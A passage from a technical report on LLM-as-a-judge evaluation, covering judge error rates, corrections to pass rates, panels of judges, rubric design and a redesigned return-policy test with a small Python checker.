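When the output is a program, a team can also test the judge's proposed correction by running it. Jin and Chen ran tests on both the original program and the judge's corrected version, and usually overturned the judge's rejection if the original passed. On MBPP, this cut the average false-fail rate from 69.0% to 28.9%, with only a small rise in false passes. But much of the gain probably came from running the original program, which a team with good tests could do without a judge.

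If a judgment fails these checks, the team should treat the output as unjudged and ask the judge again. The team should require a quotation for passes as well as fails, such as the sentence that gives the correct return period. Otherwise, the check would throw out only fails, which would bias the results toward passing, just as retrying only failures does.

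## What do judge errors do to failure reports and pass rates?

Checks on quotations and fields catch some bad judgments, but wrong verdicts with well-formed reasons still pass. How much these errors distort a failure report depends on how often the system under test actually fails.

### When real failures are rare

Suppose the shop's bot writes 1,000 replies and 10 of them are bad. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It fails 9 of the 10 bad replies, but it also fails 5% of the 990 good ones, or about 49. The report therefore lists about 58 failures, and only 9 of them (15%) are real.

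That 15% is the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on the bot as well as the judge, so the table shows the same judge's precision on three different bots.

| Bad replies in 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 10 | 58 | 9 | 15% |
| 1 | 51 | 1 | 2% |

If a team fixes 90% of its bot's faults, the precision of the judge's failure reports will fall from 67% to 15%. The drop happens because the bot has improved, but developers may think the judge has got worse.

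Raising sensitivity to 100% barely helps, since only 10 of about 60 flags, or 17%, would be right. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% helps much more, because 9 of about 19 flags, or 48%, would be right. Passes are much more trustworthy than fails here, since only one of the roughly 940 replies that the original judge passes is bad.

### The MagicSchool case

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools and serves millions of teachers. The company runs 21 LLM evaluators, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in distress, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off midway. The evaluators run offline and don't block anything a student sees. Analysts review their flags and decide whether a product needs changing.

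After a vendor upgraded a judge model, one team's pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to spend time confirming that its products were no less accurate than before. Rescoring saved replies with the new judge is a quick way to check whether the judge caused such a drop.

The flags were also unreliable on ordinary days. The team had a second LLM judge re-examine all 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations, and it corroborated only 6% of them. The other 94% weren't necessarily false, because the second judge could also miss real failures. In an audit of a separate set of 2,482 synthetic test cases, only 24 of the original evaluators' 4,002 flags were right.

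The team then changed 16 of the 21 evaluators so that each runs the same judge on the same reply up to three, four or five times and reports a failure only if every run fails the reply. The runs stop at the first pass, so most replies need only about one call. Split verdicts go to a lower-priority list.

The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many judgments of tone and teaching quality, and GPT-5.4 for checks of structure and mathematics.

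Finally, the team loosened most of the rubrics so that a reply fails only for a clear and substantial fault. For example, under the old rubric for excessive praise, a reply failed if it had three praising phrases close together, even if it also gave specific corrections. Now it fails only if it has at least five and the praise clearly crowds out the teaching.

The team wrote 570 examples of severe failures to check that the evaluators still caught serious problems. The table compares the original evaluators with the new ones.

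| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by evaluator | 73–100% | 100% |

An analyst would have had to read about 167 of the old flags to find each real failure, compared with about two now. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the team combined the changes differently for each evaluator. Based on their records, Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubrics mattered most.

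### What a perfect catch rate leaves unknown

The 570 severe failures were deliberately obvious. In one, a student's essay includes a statement that they want to hurt themselves, and the AI comments only on the essay. The team dropped borderline cases and kept an example only if several LLM judges recognized it as a failure. Judges will do well on examples chosen partly because judges got them right. Some evaluators were also tested on very few examples. Catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, even for failures this obvious.

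Nobody measured the catch rate for moderate failures, such as an explanation that is mostly sound but skips a step the student needs. That rate may well have fallen, because judges following the softer rubrics must pass anything debatable, and each reply gets several chances to pass in the repeated runs.

The rise in correct flags from 24 to 43 is some evidence against a large loss. However, 30 of the 43 came from the evaluators for malformed and truncated replies, where failures are easy to recognize. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, and only 13 of those (22%) were correct. The team didn't label the cases that neither version flagged, so it doesn't know how many failures both versions missed.

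The precision figures are also less certain than they look. The team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases it used to measure precision, so precision on new cases may be lower. People checked all 88 new flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the 4,002 old ones, which could have discarded real failures. The paper is also inconsistent about the 20 flags for incomplete replies, which are described as false in the text but as real in a table caption. If the other counts are correct, these flags must be false, because adding them to the 30 correct flags for malformed and truncated replies would give 50, more than the reported total of 43.

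The trade-off still makes sense for MagicSchool's queue, where analysts' time is scarce and a separate system screens live conversations. Rohlfs and colleagues say it would be wrong for front-line moderation. It would also be a poor choice for the shop's return-period gate, where a false pass can reach customers.

### What the unanimous-fail rule costs

Requiring all three runs to fail has the same effect as retrying a failed test twice: fewer false fails but more false passes. If the runs are independent:

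panel specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity)³

panel sensitivity = sensitivity³

Suppose a single run of the judge has a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 95%. If a failure is reported only when three independent runs all flag the reply, specificity rises to 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, but sensitivity falls to 0.95³, or 86%. With 10 bad replies in 1,000, precision would rise from 9% to 90%, and the judge would miss about one more bad reply.

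The average sensitivity doesn't show which failures the rule misses. The table illustrates this with made-up catch rates for three kinds of bad reply.

| Kind of failure | One run catches it | All three runs catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 99% | 97% |
| Moderate | 70% | 34% |
| Subtle | 40% | 6% |

The rule missed about two-thirds of the moderate failures, but on a test set of obvious failures the loss would be two percentage points. The list of split verdicts recovers only some of the missed failures, because the panel stops if the first run passes a reply, leaving no record of whether later runs would have failed it.

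As with majority voting, the gain is smaller in practice because repeated runs don't remove errors that a judge makes every time. Before changing any rubrics, MagicSchool ran three of its evaluators three times instead of once, and the number of flags fell by only about 40% on average. If most of those flags had been independent errors, nearly all would have disappeared.

These errors can be concentrated in particular items. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B checked coding agents' work against each rubric item nine times. It was wrong in most runs on 19.8% of the items, and its runs on those items were right only 10.5% of the time.

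Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of good replies, and half of these errors are on replies it fails every time. Three runs remove almost all the random errors but none of the repeated ones, so specificity rises to only about 95%, instead of the 99.9% it would reach if all the errors were random. In the example with 10 bad replies in 1,000, precision would be 15% instead of 90%.

Using different models doesn't make the votes independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. If the models had been equally accurate but independent, it would have matched 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so agreement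 among models may be more reliable on clearer questions.

### Correcting a pass rate

A dashboard usually also gives one pass rate for the whole suite. False passes and false fails partly cancel out in this number, but rarely completely. The observed failure rate combines the bad replies that the judge catches with the good ones that it wrongly fails:

observed failure rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true failure rate)

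Solving this for the true failure rate gives:

true failure rate = (observed failure rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% and fails 20% of replies, the true failure rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or 23%. The dashboard shows a pass rate of 80%, but the true rate is 77%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For the shop's judge:

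| True failure rate | Average observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 14% | 14% |
| 23% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% |

Judge errors lower the measured pass rate of a good bot and raise that of a bad one. A gate that requires at least 95% of 200 tests to pass would block a flawless bot about 42% of the time.

The formula gives a negative estimate if the observed failure rate is below 5%. For example, an observed rate of 3% becomes −3%. A small negative value may be due to chance, and the team can report it as zero. If negative estimates keep occurring, the judge's specificity on the current replies must be higher than the team estimated.

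### Detecting a regression

Suppose a new prompt raises the bot's true failure rate from 10% to 15%. The judge's observed rate rises only from 11.5% to 14.75%, so a 5-point regression looks like 3.25 points. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the observed difference is always the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.65 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that fails good and bad replies equally often.

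A smaller difference takes more replies to detect. With perfect grading and separate questions for each version, the shop would need about 680 replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point regression at the usual 5% significance level. With this judge, it would need about 1,690.

Asking both versions the same questions reduces these numbers, because the team can compare only the questions where the verdict changed. Even so, *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a comparison on 60 shared tasks would detect a true 5-point improvement only 7.9% of the time. An improvement of that size changes about three of the 60 verdicts, while the statistical test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks. These figures leave out judge errors, which would add false changes in both directions, so a suite scored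 by an LLM judge needs even more tasks.

### How certain is the corrected rate?

The shop has to estimate its judge's sensitivity and specificity from labelled replies, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected failure rate. For large samples, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance as:

variance = [F(1 − F) ÷ n + T² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ b + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ g] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

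Here F is the observed failure rate among n judged replies, and T is the corrected rate. Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from b bad and g good labelled replies.

Suppose the judge fails 20% of 1,000 replies. On the labelled set, it failed 28 of 40 bad replies and passed 95 of 100 good ones. The corrected failure rate is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 31%. An interval that ignored judge errors would run from 17.5% to 22.5%, which looks more precise but excludes the corrected rate.

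Judging an unlimited number of replies would reduce the margin of error only from 8 points to 7, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 140 labels.

If the team instead ignored the judge and had people label 140 randomly chosen replies, the margin would also be about 7 points. So this judge doesn't improve the estimate of the overall failure rate, although it can still help find individual failures.

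The paper calculates how good a judge must be for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged replies and equal sensitivity and specificity. If half the replies are bad, sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 85%. By the same formula, both must be at least about 93% if 10% of replies are bad and 99% if 1% are bad. The paper tested seven judges on pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None was good enough on those comparisons, although one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

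### When the correction makes things worse

The formula divides by Youden's J, so its estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak. It also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the replies being tested as on the labelled ones. A new version of the bot can make that assumption false even if the judge is unchanged.

Suppose the old bot fails 15% of the time and the new one 17%, but the new bot's wrong replies are more convincing, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 70% to 60%. The observed failure rate falls from 14.75% to 14.35%, and a real regression looks like a slight improvement. Correcting both rates with the old sensitivity gives 15% and 14.4%, which increases the false improvement from 0.4 to 0.6 points.

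Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both results with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded any Gemma lead. The judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model's result with the judge's error rates for that model gave an interval that no longer excluded a Gemma lead, but it ran from −64 to +53 points.

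Biology was the worst case that Fiedler presented in detail, but a judge's errors can also differ between versions of the same system. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software issues, using the projects' own tests as the standard. Three judges assessed each pair, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons the judge's errors differed detectably between versions. In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. Correcting the new version's results with error rates from the old one raised the error in the measured difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase came from noise in the estimated error rates, which the correction amplifies.

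The judges were also more likely to accept faulty patches from more capable agents. This is a particular problem for detecting regressions, since a better model's mistakes may be harder to see. With customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalized a procedural habit that didn't affect the benchmark's score.

A scorer with high overall accuracy can still produce such distortions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then measured whether pressure in a follow-up prompt led to more false claims. The automatic scorer, which combined rules with an LLM judge, had an F1 score of 0.916. With this scorer, one pressuring prompt appeared to raise the rate of false claims by 9.3 points, but with a separate LLM rater the increase was only 2.3 points, which could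 have been chance.

In another comparison, Crayton had too few labels to correct the scorer's result usefully. The prompts differed by 11.3 points under the scorer and 7.0 under the separate rater. Correcting the scorer's result with 48 labelled answers per prompt gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to help anyone choose between the prompts. The separate rater was itself a model, so its labels may also be wrong.

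### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference corrects a pass rate without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the replies, and the team subtracts the judge's pass rate on that sample from the human pass rate. It then adds the difference to the judge's pass rate on all the other replies.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 replies and people label 100 of them at random. They fail 22 and the judge fails 19 of the same 100, so the judge's failure rate is 3 points too low. If the judge fails 20% of the other 900 replies, adding those 3 points gives an estimate of 23% for all 1,000.

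With a poor judge, this adjustment can be noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human failure rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and the estimate is 22 + (20 − 19) = 23%. With λ = 0, it uses only the human labels and gives 22%. The method chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples even the original method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

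Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of the replies being measured, so last month's labels can mislead if the bot's failure rate has changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Li and Fiedler found that both often change between systems, so labelling a new random sample for each version is safer.

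How much the judge adds depends on its correlation with the human labels, ρ. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own:

effective labels = labels ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ all replies)]

For the shop's judge, with a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 95% and a true failure rate of 23%, ρ² is about 0.47, and 100 human labels combined with the judge are worth about 173 labels alone. The judge at the start of this section was better, with a sensitivity of 90%, but only 1% of the replies were bad. Its ρ² is therefore only about 0.13, and 100 labels are worth about 113. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge for such estimates if it is below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 labels for each version in a comparison, and never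 fewer than 15.

Arawjo also shows that judges' scores can need correction even when they agree well with people's. Six LLM judges graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings (kappa 0.66). A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between the topics, but the human scores for all the essays showed none. After prediction-powered correction with 30 human labels per topic, the false difference was no longer significant.

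Judge bias can also hide an improvement. In a simulation by Arawjo, a new prompt made written feedback better but shorter, and the judge favored long answers, so its scores showed no difference between the prompts. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each prompt gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5.

These gains may be smaller when two versions of the same system are compared. In Li's coding experiment, adding the judge to 80 human-labelled tasks narrowed the confidence interval for the difference by only 5%. Two versions tend to succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so nearly all the information about the difference comes from the few tasks where their results differ, and a judge helps only if it gets those right. To check for a regression in the return period, the shop may do better to label the same questions for both versions than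 to collect thousands more verdicts.

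## Which judge designs make fewer errors?

A team needs fewer labels and corrections if its judge makes fewer mistakes. Each change to a judge targets a particular kind of mistake, so it helps to know which kind the judge makes.

| Change | Error it is meant to remove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the judge a source or stored answer | verdicts based on the judge's own beliefs | longer prompts |
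| Ask about one requirement per call | one fault lost among other impressions | more calls |
| Use a stronger or specially trained judge | misreading and faulty reasoning | higher price, or training data |
| Poll several different models | mistakes peculiar to one model | several times the calls |
| Let the judge run code | miscalculation and guesses about behavior | time and a safe place to run it |
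| Replace the judge with code | all of these, where a rule exists | writing the rule |

### Sources and stored answers

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much judges improve when they see the material that an output was supposed to follow. Three judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims, once without the document and once with it. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it was much less accurate than any judge with it.

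The judge may not need the whole source. In a test on answers written from retrieved passages, a judge given only the three sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the researchers instead numbered the sentences of the full source and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell to 2.88 and detection barely changed. When the judge was given a document from an unrelated question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source.

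A stored answer can also cause errors when many answers are acceptable. A judge given a news article wrongly flagged 31% of correct summary sentences, and this rose to 70% when it was also given a good human-written summary. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated a sentence as unsupported whenever the stored summary left out that point. This result comes from one judge and one dataset. On questions with a single correct answer, the stored answer helped, raising balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. The shop can therefore use a stored answer for "How long do I have to return a jacket?" but should use the policy itself for "How do returns work?"

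The prompt should also explain how to use the reference answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that pairwise judging improved only modestly when the prompt included a reference answer but gave little guidance on using it.

A judge may overrule the reference answer even when told to grade by it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges this instruction but replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning seems to help, since Qwen-3-30B dropped to 49.3% and its reasoning version only to 85.2%.

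Many of the random replacements were absurd, and plausible ones usually caused smaller drops. The risk is therefore mainly for shops with unusual policies, such as a return period of 400 days rather than 30, and they should check that their judge accepts the right answer.

### Which text should the judge break into items?

A judge can list the claims in the reply and check each against the policy, or list the points in the policy and check whether the reply covers them. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared both methods to a single overall rubric.

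Listing the reference's points worked far better for detecting omissions. On one dataset of incomplete and complete answers, GPT-4.1 was right 93.3% of the time when it listed the reference's points, 72.0% with the overall rubric and 56.5% when it listed the answer's claims. Checking only the answer's claims can miss an omission because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct. Listing the reference's points used 28–29% more tokens than the overall rubric. For answers containing a common misconception, listing the answer's claims did at least as well as the overall rubric.

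The omissions were artificial, because complete answers copied the reference exactly and incomplete ones contained half of it. On 60 examples that a person labelled more leniently, listing the answer's claims did slightly better than the overall rubric. The choice therefore depends on how much an omission matters. The shop should itemise the policy to catch a missing "goods must be unused" condition, and the reply to catch an invented restocking fee.

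### RuVerBench

The largest test of item-by-item checking in this report is RuVerBench, introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Each of its 2,458 examples has one model output, one rubric item and a human label for whether the output satisfies the item. In 1,615 examples, the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens. The other 843 use the full record of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400 tokens. An item for one of these records might require the agent to read a file before editing it.

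Two groups labelled every example separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808. The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The researchers had already removed about 6% of the source items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so a team's own rubric may be harder to apply.

Eighteen models served as judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best balanced accuracy on research reports, 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the best on coding, 89.4%. The human groups averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding against the final labels, so the best judges roughly matched them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% on research reports, barely better than guessing. Judges typically erred by passing an item that the output met only in part, or by failing an item over a requirement it didn't contain.

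The researchers then tried several changes on a fifth of the examples. The table shows how many points each one raised or lowered the score on coding work, with the strongest judge first.

| Judge | Stricter prompt | Three votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
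| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | +0.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

Even a strong judge can score worse with a bad prompt. The benchmark's paper concludes that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, and the two weakest did gain the most from a strict one, but the strongest lost 9.2 points. The sample is small, probably with only about 30 coding items that the output failed to satisfy, so one changed verdict on such an item can move a score by nearly two points.

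Most of the gain from voting came within three to five votes, where each vote is a separate run of the same judge. GPT-OSS-120B got worse with nine votes because voting reinforced its usual mistakes.

Putting several items into one call reduced accuracy far more on coding work than on the shorter research reports, where the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding work, GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two items per call and 35.4 with five, and every judge lost accuracy once a call held four or five. A loss of 35 points from GLM-5.1's score of 80.8 on the full coding set would leave it below random guessing, so divided attention may not explain the whole loss.

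Checking five items on an average coding record means sending about 247,000 tokens with separate calls, compared with 49,000 in a single call. The shop's replies are short, so separate calls add a trivial number of tokens there.

### More items, more ways to fail

Itemised rubrics can bring judges close to experts. In *PRBench* (2025), GPT-4.1's agreement with experts on individual criteria (kappa 0.605) was similar to the experts' agreement with each other (0.589). But false fails add up when every item is mandatory. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work, has 791 criteria for 70 tasks, about 11 per task, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. A judge with 95% specificity on each item and independent errors would wrongly fail 43% of perfect attempts.

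Clearer items make each check more accurate, but when every check must pass, a single mistaken fail rejects a correct output. Suppose a judge has 90% specificity when it gives one overall verdict. Splitting that verdict into 11 items, each able to fail the output, reduces false fails only if specificity on each item exceeds 99%.

A judge wrongly fails fewer good outputs when only a short list of items is mandatory. In *KWBench* (2026), the judge checks 15 criteria in separate calls, five of them mandatory, five good to have and five ideal. If the judge had 98% specificity on each item, requiring all 15 to pass would wrongly fail 26% of good outputs, while requiring only the five mandatory items to pass would wrongly fail 10%. The other ten can still count toward a score.

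False fails are a risk with such rubrics. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three LLM judges were stricter than experts on individual items. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a rubric of specific named criteria wrongly passed 6 of 52 failed customer-service runs, compared with 9 for G-Eval. But both methods wrongly failed 8 of the 10 successful runs. The rubric therefore made 14 errors in 62 verdicts, while a judge that failed every run would have made 10.

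An itemised rubric also can't catch a fault that no item mentions. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. If the rubric checks only the label, the amounts and the other sheets, totals that won't update when someone edits the data still get full marks. Comparing different attempts at the same task reveals such gaps.

More detailed rubric wording can make judges agree more with each other without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric for news summaries raised agreement between judges by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but did not detectably change their agreement with experts.

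### Judges trained for grading

Training can make a very small judge agree more often with a larger one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted in the usual way matched the reference labels, which GPT-4o supplied, on 52.3% of criteria. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, matched them on 74.6%. The gain shows that the probe learned to imitate GPT-4o, including any mistakes.

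Kumar and colleagues also tested an entailment model, which is trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. On answers that stayed close to their source, it found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more freely, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a specialised judge like this needs to be tested on the kind of text it will grade.

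### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems

Suppose three judges from different companies each make 10 mistakes on the same 100 replies. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about 3 replies. But suppose all three misjudge the same 8 replies, and each judge's other 2 mistakes are on replies that the others get right. The vote corrects those other mistakes and is still wrong on the 8, so using three judges instead of one triples the judging cost and reduces the error rate from 10% to 8%.

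A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In the example r is 0.78, so three judges are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 0.2 percentage points higher than its best member on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before judging raised the correlation to 0.456.

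Other studies also show that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. Both studies tested models on answering questions, not on grading answers.

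Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels data for online shops, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. But in Kohli's panel, the two most correlated judges came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

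In RuVerBench, the errors of the three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, which seems more promising for a mixed panel. But independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, if overlap means the errors two judges share as a proportion of all the errors either makes. RuVerBench didn't test a mixed panel.

A team with enough labels to identify its best judge will often do as well with that judge alone as with a panel. Without labels, a panel protects against accidentally picking the worst judge. Split votes are good candidates for human review, because when Kohli's panel split, its majority was right only 63.1% of the time, far less often than when it was unanimous.

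### Judges compared with executable checks

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with Vouch, a library of checks that run as code. Language models had written programs that simulate processes such as loan applications and answer what-if questions about them. In one set of records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. A generated program ignored the recorded times and always used one day, so it reproduced the records perfectly but gave a wrong answer when asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second.

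Vouch tests for this by changing the time for another applicant and checking that the program's output changes too. If a test fails, Vouch withholds the answer.

Any judge can avoid errors by accepting almost nothing, so the methods were compared at equal coverage. Each judge released about as many answers as Vouch did, starting with those it was most confident about. All three judges in the table used Claude Haiku 5.5.

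| What the judge could do | Answers judged | Wrong among those the judge released | Wrong among those Vouch released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the program and the answer | 2,028 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Read the program only | 6,352 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Run the program | 679 | 1.4% | 0.0% |

No confidence threshold made these judges as reliable as Vouch. On the platform that produced most of the errors, whenever one of them released more than 5% of answers, at least 1.8% of the released answers were wrong, while Vouch released 81% with none wrong.

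Access to tools helped less than it might have because the judge often didn't use them. The Haiku judge that could run the program did so in only 41.8% of cases and decided the rest by reading. A team that gives its judge tools can check the log to confirm that the judge used them.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, tied with Vouch, so the result doesn't show that code beats every judge. That comparison covered only 101 answers in the reading test and 32 in the test with tools. Vouch also withheld 7.1% of the correct answers, and it withheld everything when the researchers changed a rule of the process.

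The setting also favored code. Every question had one exact answer, the process had written rules, and the researchers knew how the output had to change when they changed an input and reran the program. They also wrote the tests for each kind of change by hand. Nobody can write such a rule for whether a reply is clear or polite. But part of the shop's test has an exact answer, and code can take over that part.

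### The return-policy test, redesigned

The original test asked one judge to check both the return period and any invented conditions. In the new version, code checks the number of days first.

```python
import re

WORDS = {"fourteen": "14", "thirty": "30", "sixty": "60"}

def check_days(reply, policy_days=30):
    text = reply.lower()
    for word, digits in WORDS.items():
        text = text.replace(word, digits)
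    numbers = {int(n) for n in re.findall(r"\d+", text)}
    if policy_days not in numbers:
        return "fail"
    stated = re.search(rf"\b{policy_days}[ -]days?\b", text)
    if numbers == {policy_days} and stated:
        return "pass"
    return "unclear"
```

The function passes a reply if 30 is the only number in it and "day" or "days" follows. It fails a reply that never mentions 30, which is right only if the shop requires an exact period in days. A real version needs a full list of number words.

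Anything else counts as unclear and goes to the judge with a narrow question: "How many days does this reply give the customer to return goods?" The judge returns a number, and code compares it with the policy. The judge doesn't need the right answer to do this, so any bias toward normal return periods is less likely to affect the result.

| Reply | Code | Judge's number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
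| You have thirty days from the day it arrives. | pass | not needed | pass |
| You have 14 days to send the jacket back. | fail | not needed | fail |
| You have about a month. | fail | not needed | fail |
| We dropped the limit of 30 days, so you now have 60. | unclear | 60 | fail |
| You mentioned 60 days, but the limit is 30. | unclear | 30 | pass |

A second judge call receives the policy as numbered sentences and answers one question: "Does the reply state a condition or fee that the policy doesn't contain?" The judge must quote any it finds, and the reply fails if the answer is yes. A third call checks whether the reply says that goods must be unused. The shop records the third result as a score, so that result can't block a release.

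Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies when checking the return period and 2% when checking for invented conditions. If those errors are independent, the old design would wrongly fail about 14 of 200 good replies. If code correctly checks the period in 90% of those replies and the judge checks the rest with the same 5% error rate, the new design would wrongly fail about 5. Most of these errors would come from the conditions question, so its prompt is the next one to improve.

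The code can still pass a wrong reply, such as "You no longer have 30 days", because it contains the right number. The team should add a few such replies to its labelled set and see whether the second call catches them.

The shop can also use Vouch's method by changing the policy in the bot's prompt to 45 days, asking the same question and calling `check_days` with 45. If the bot still answers "30 days", it has been ignoring the policy, which the ordinary test would never detect.

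## How should a judge be validated before it can block a release?

The error rates behind the comparison of the old and new return-policy tests were assumptions. Before the new test can block a release, the shop has to measure them on replies whose correct verdict it already knows. It could work in this order:

1. Write down what the test will decide.
2. Collect real replies and add enough bad ones.
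3. Label a small batch to settle the rubric, then freeze it.
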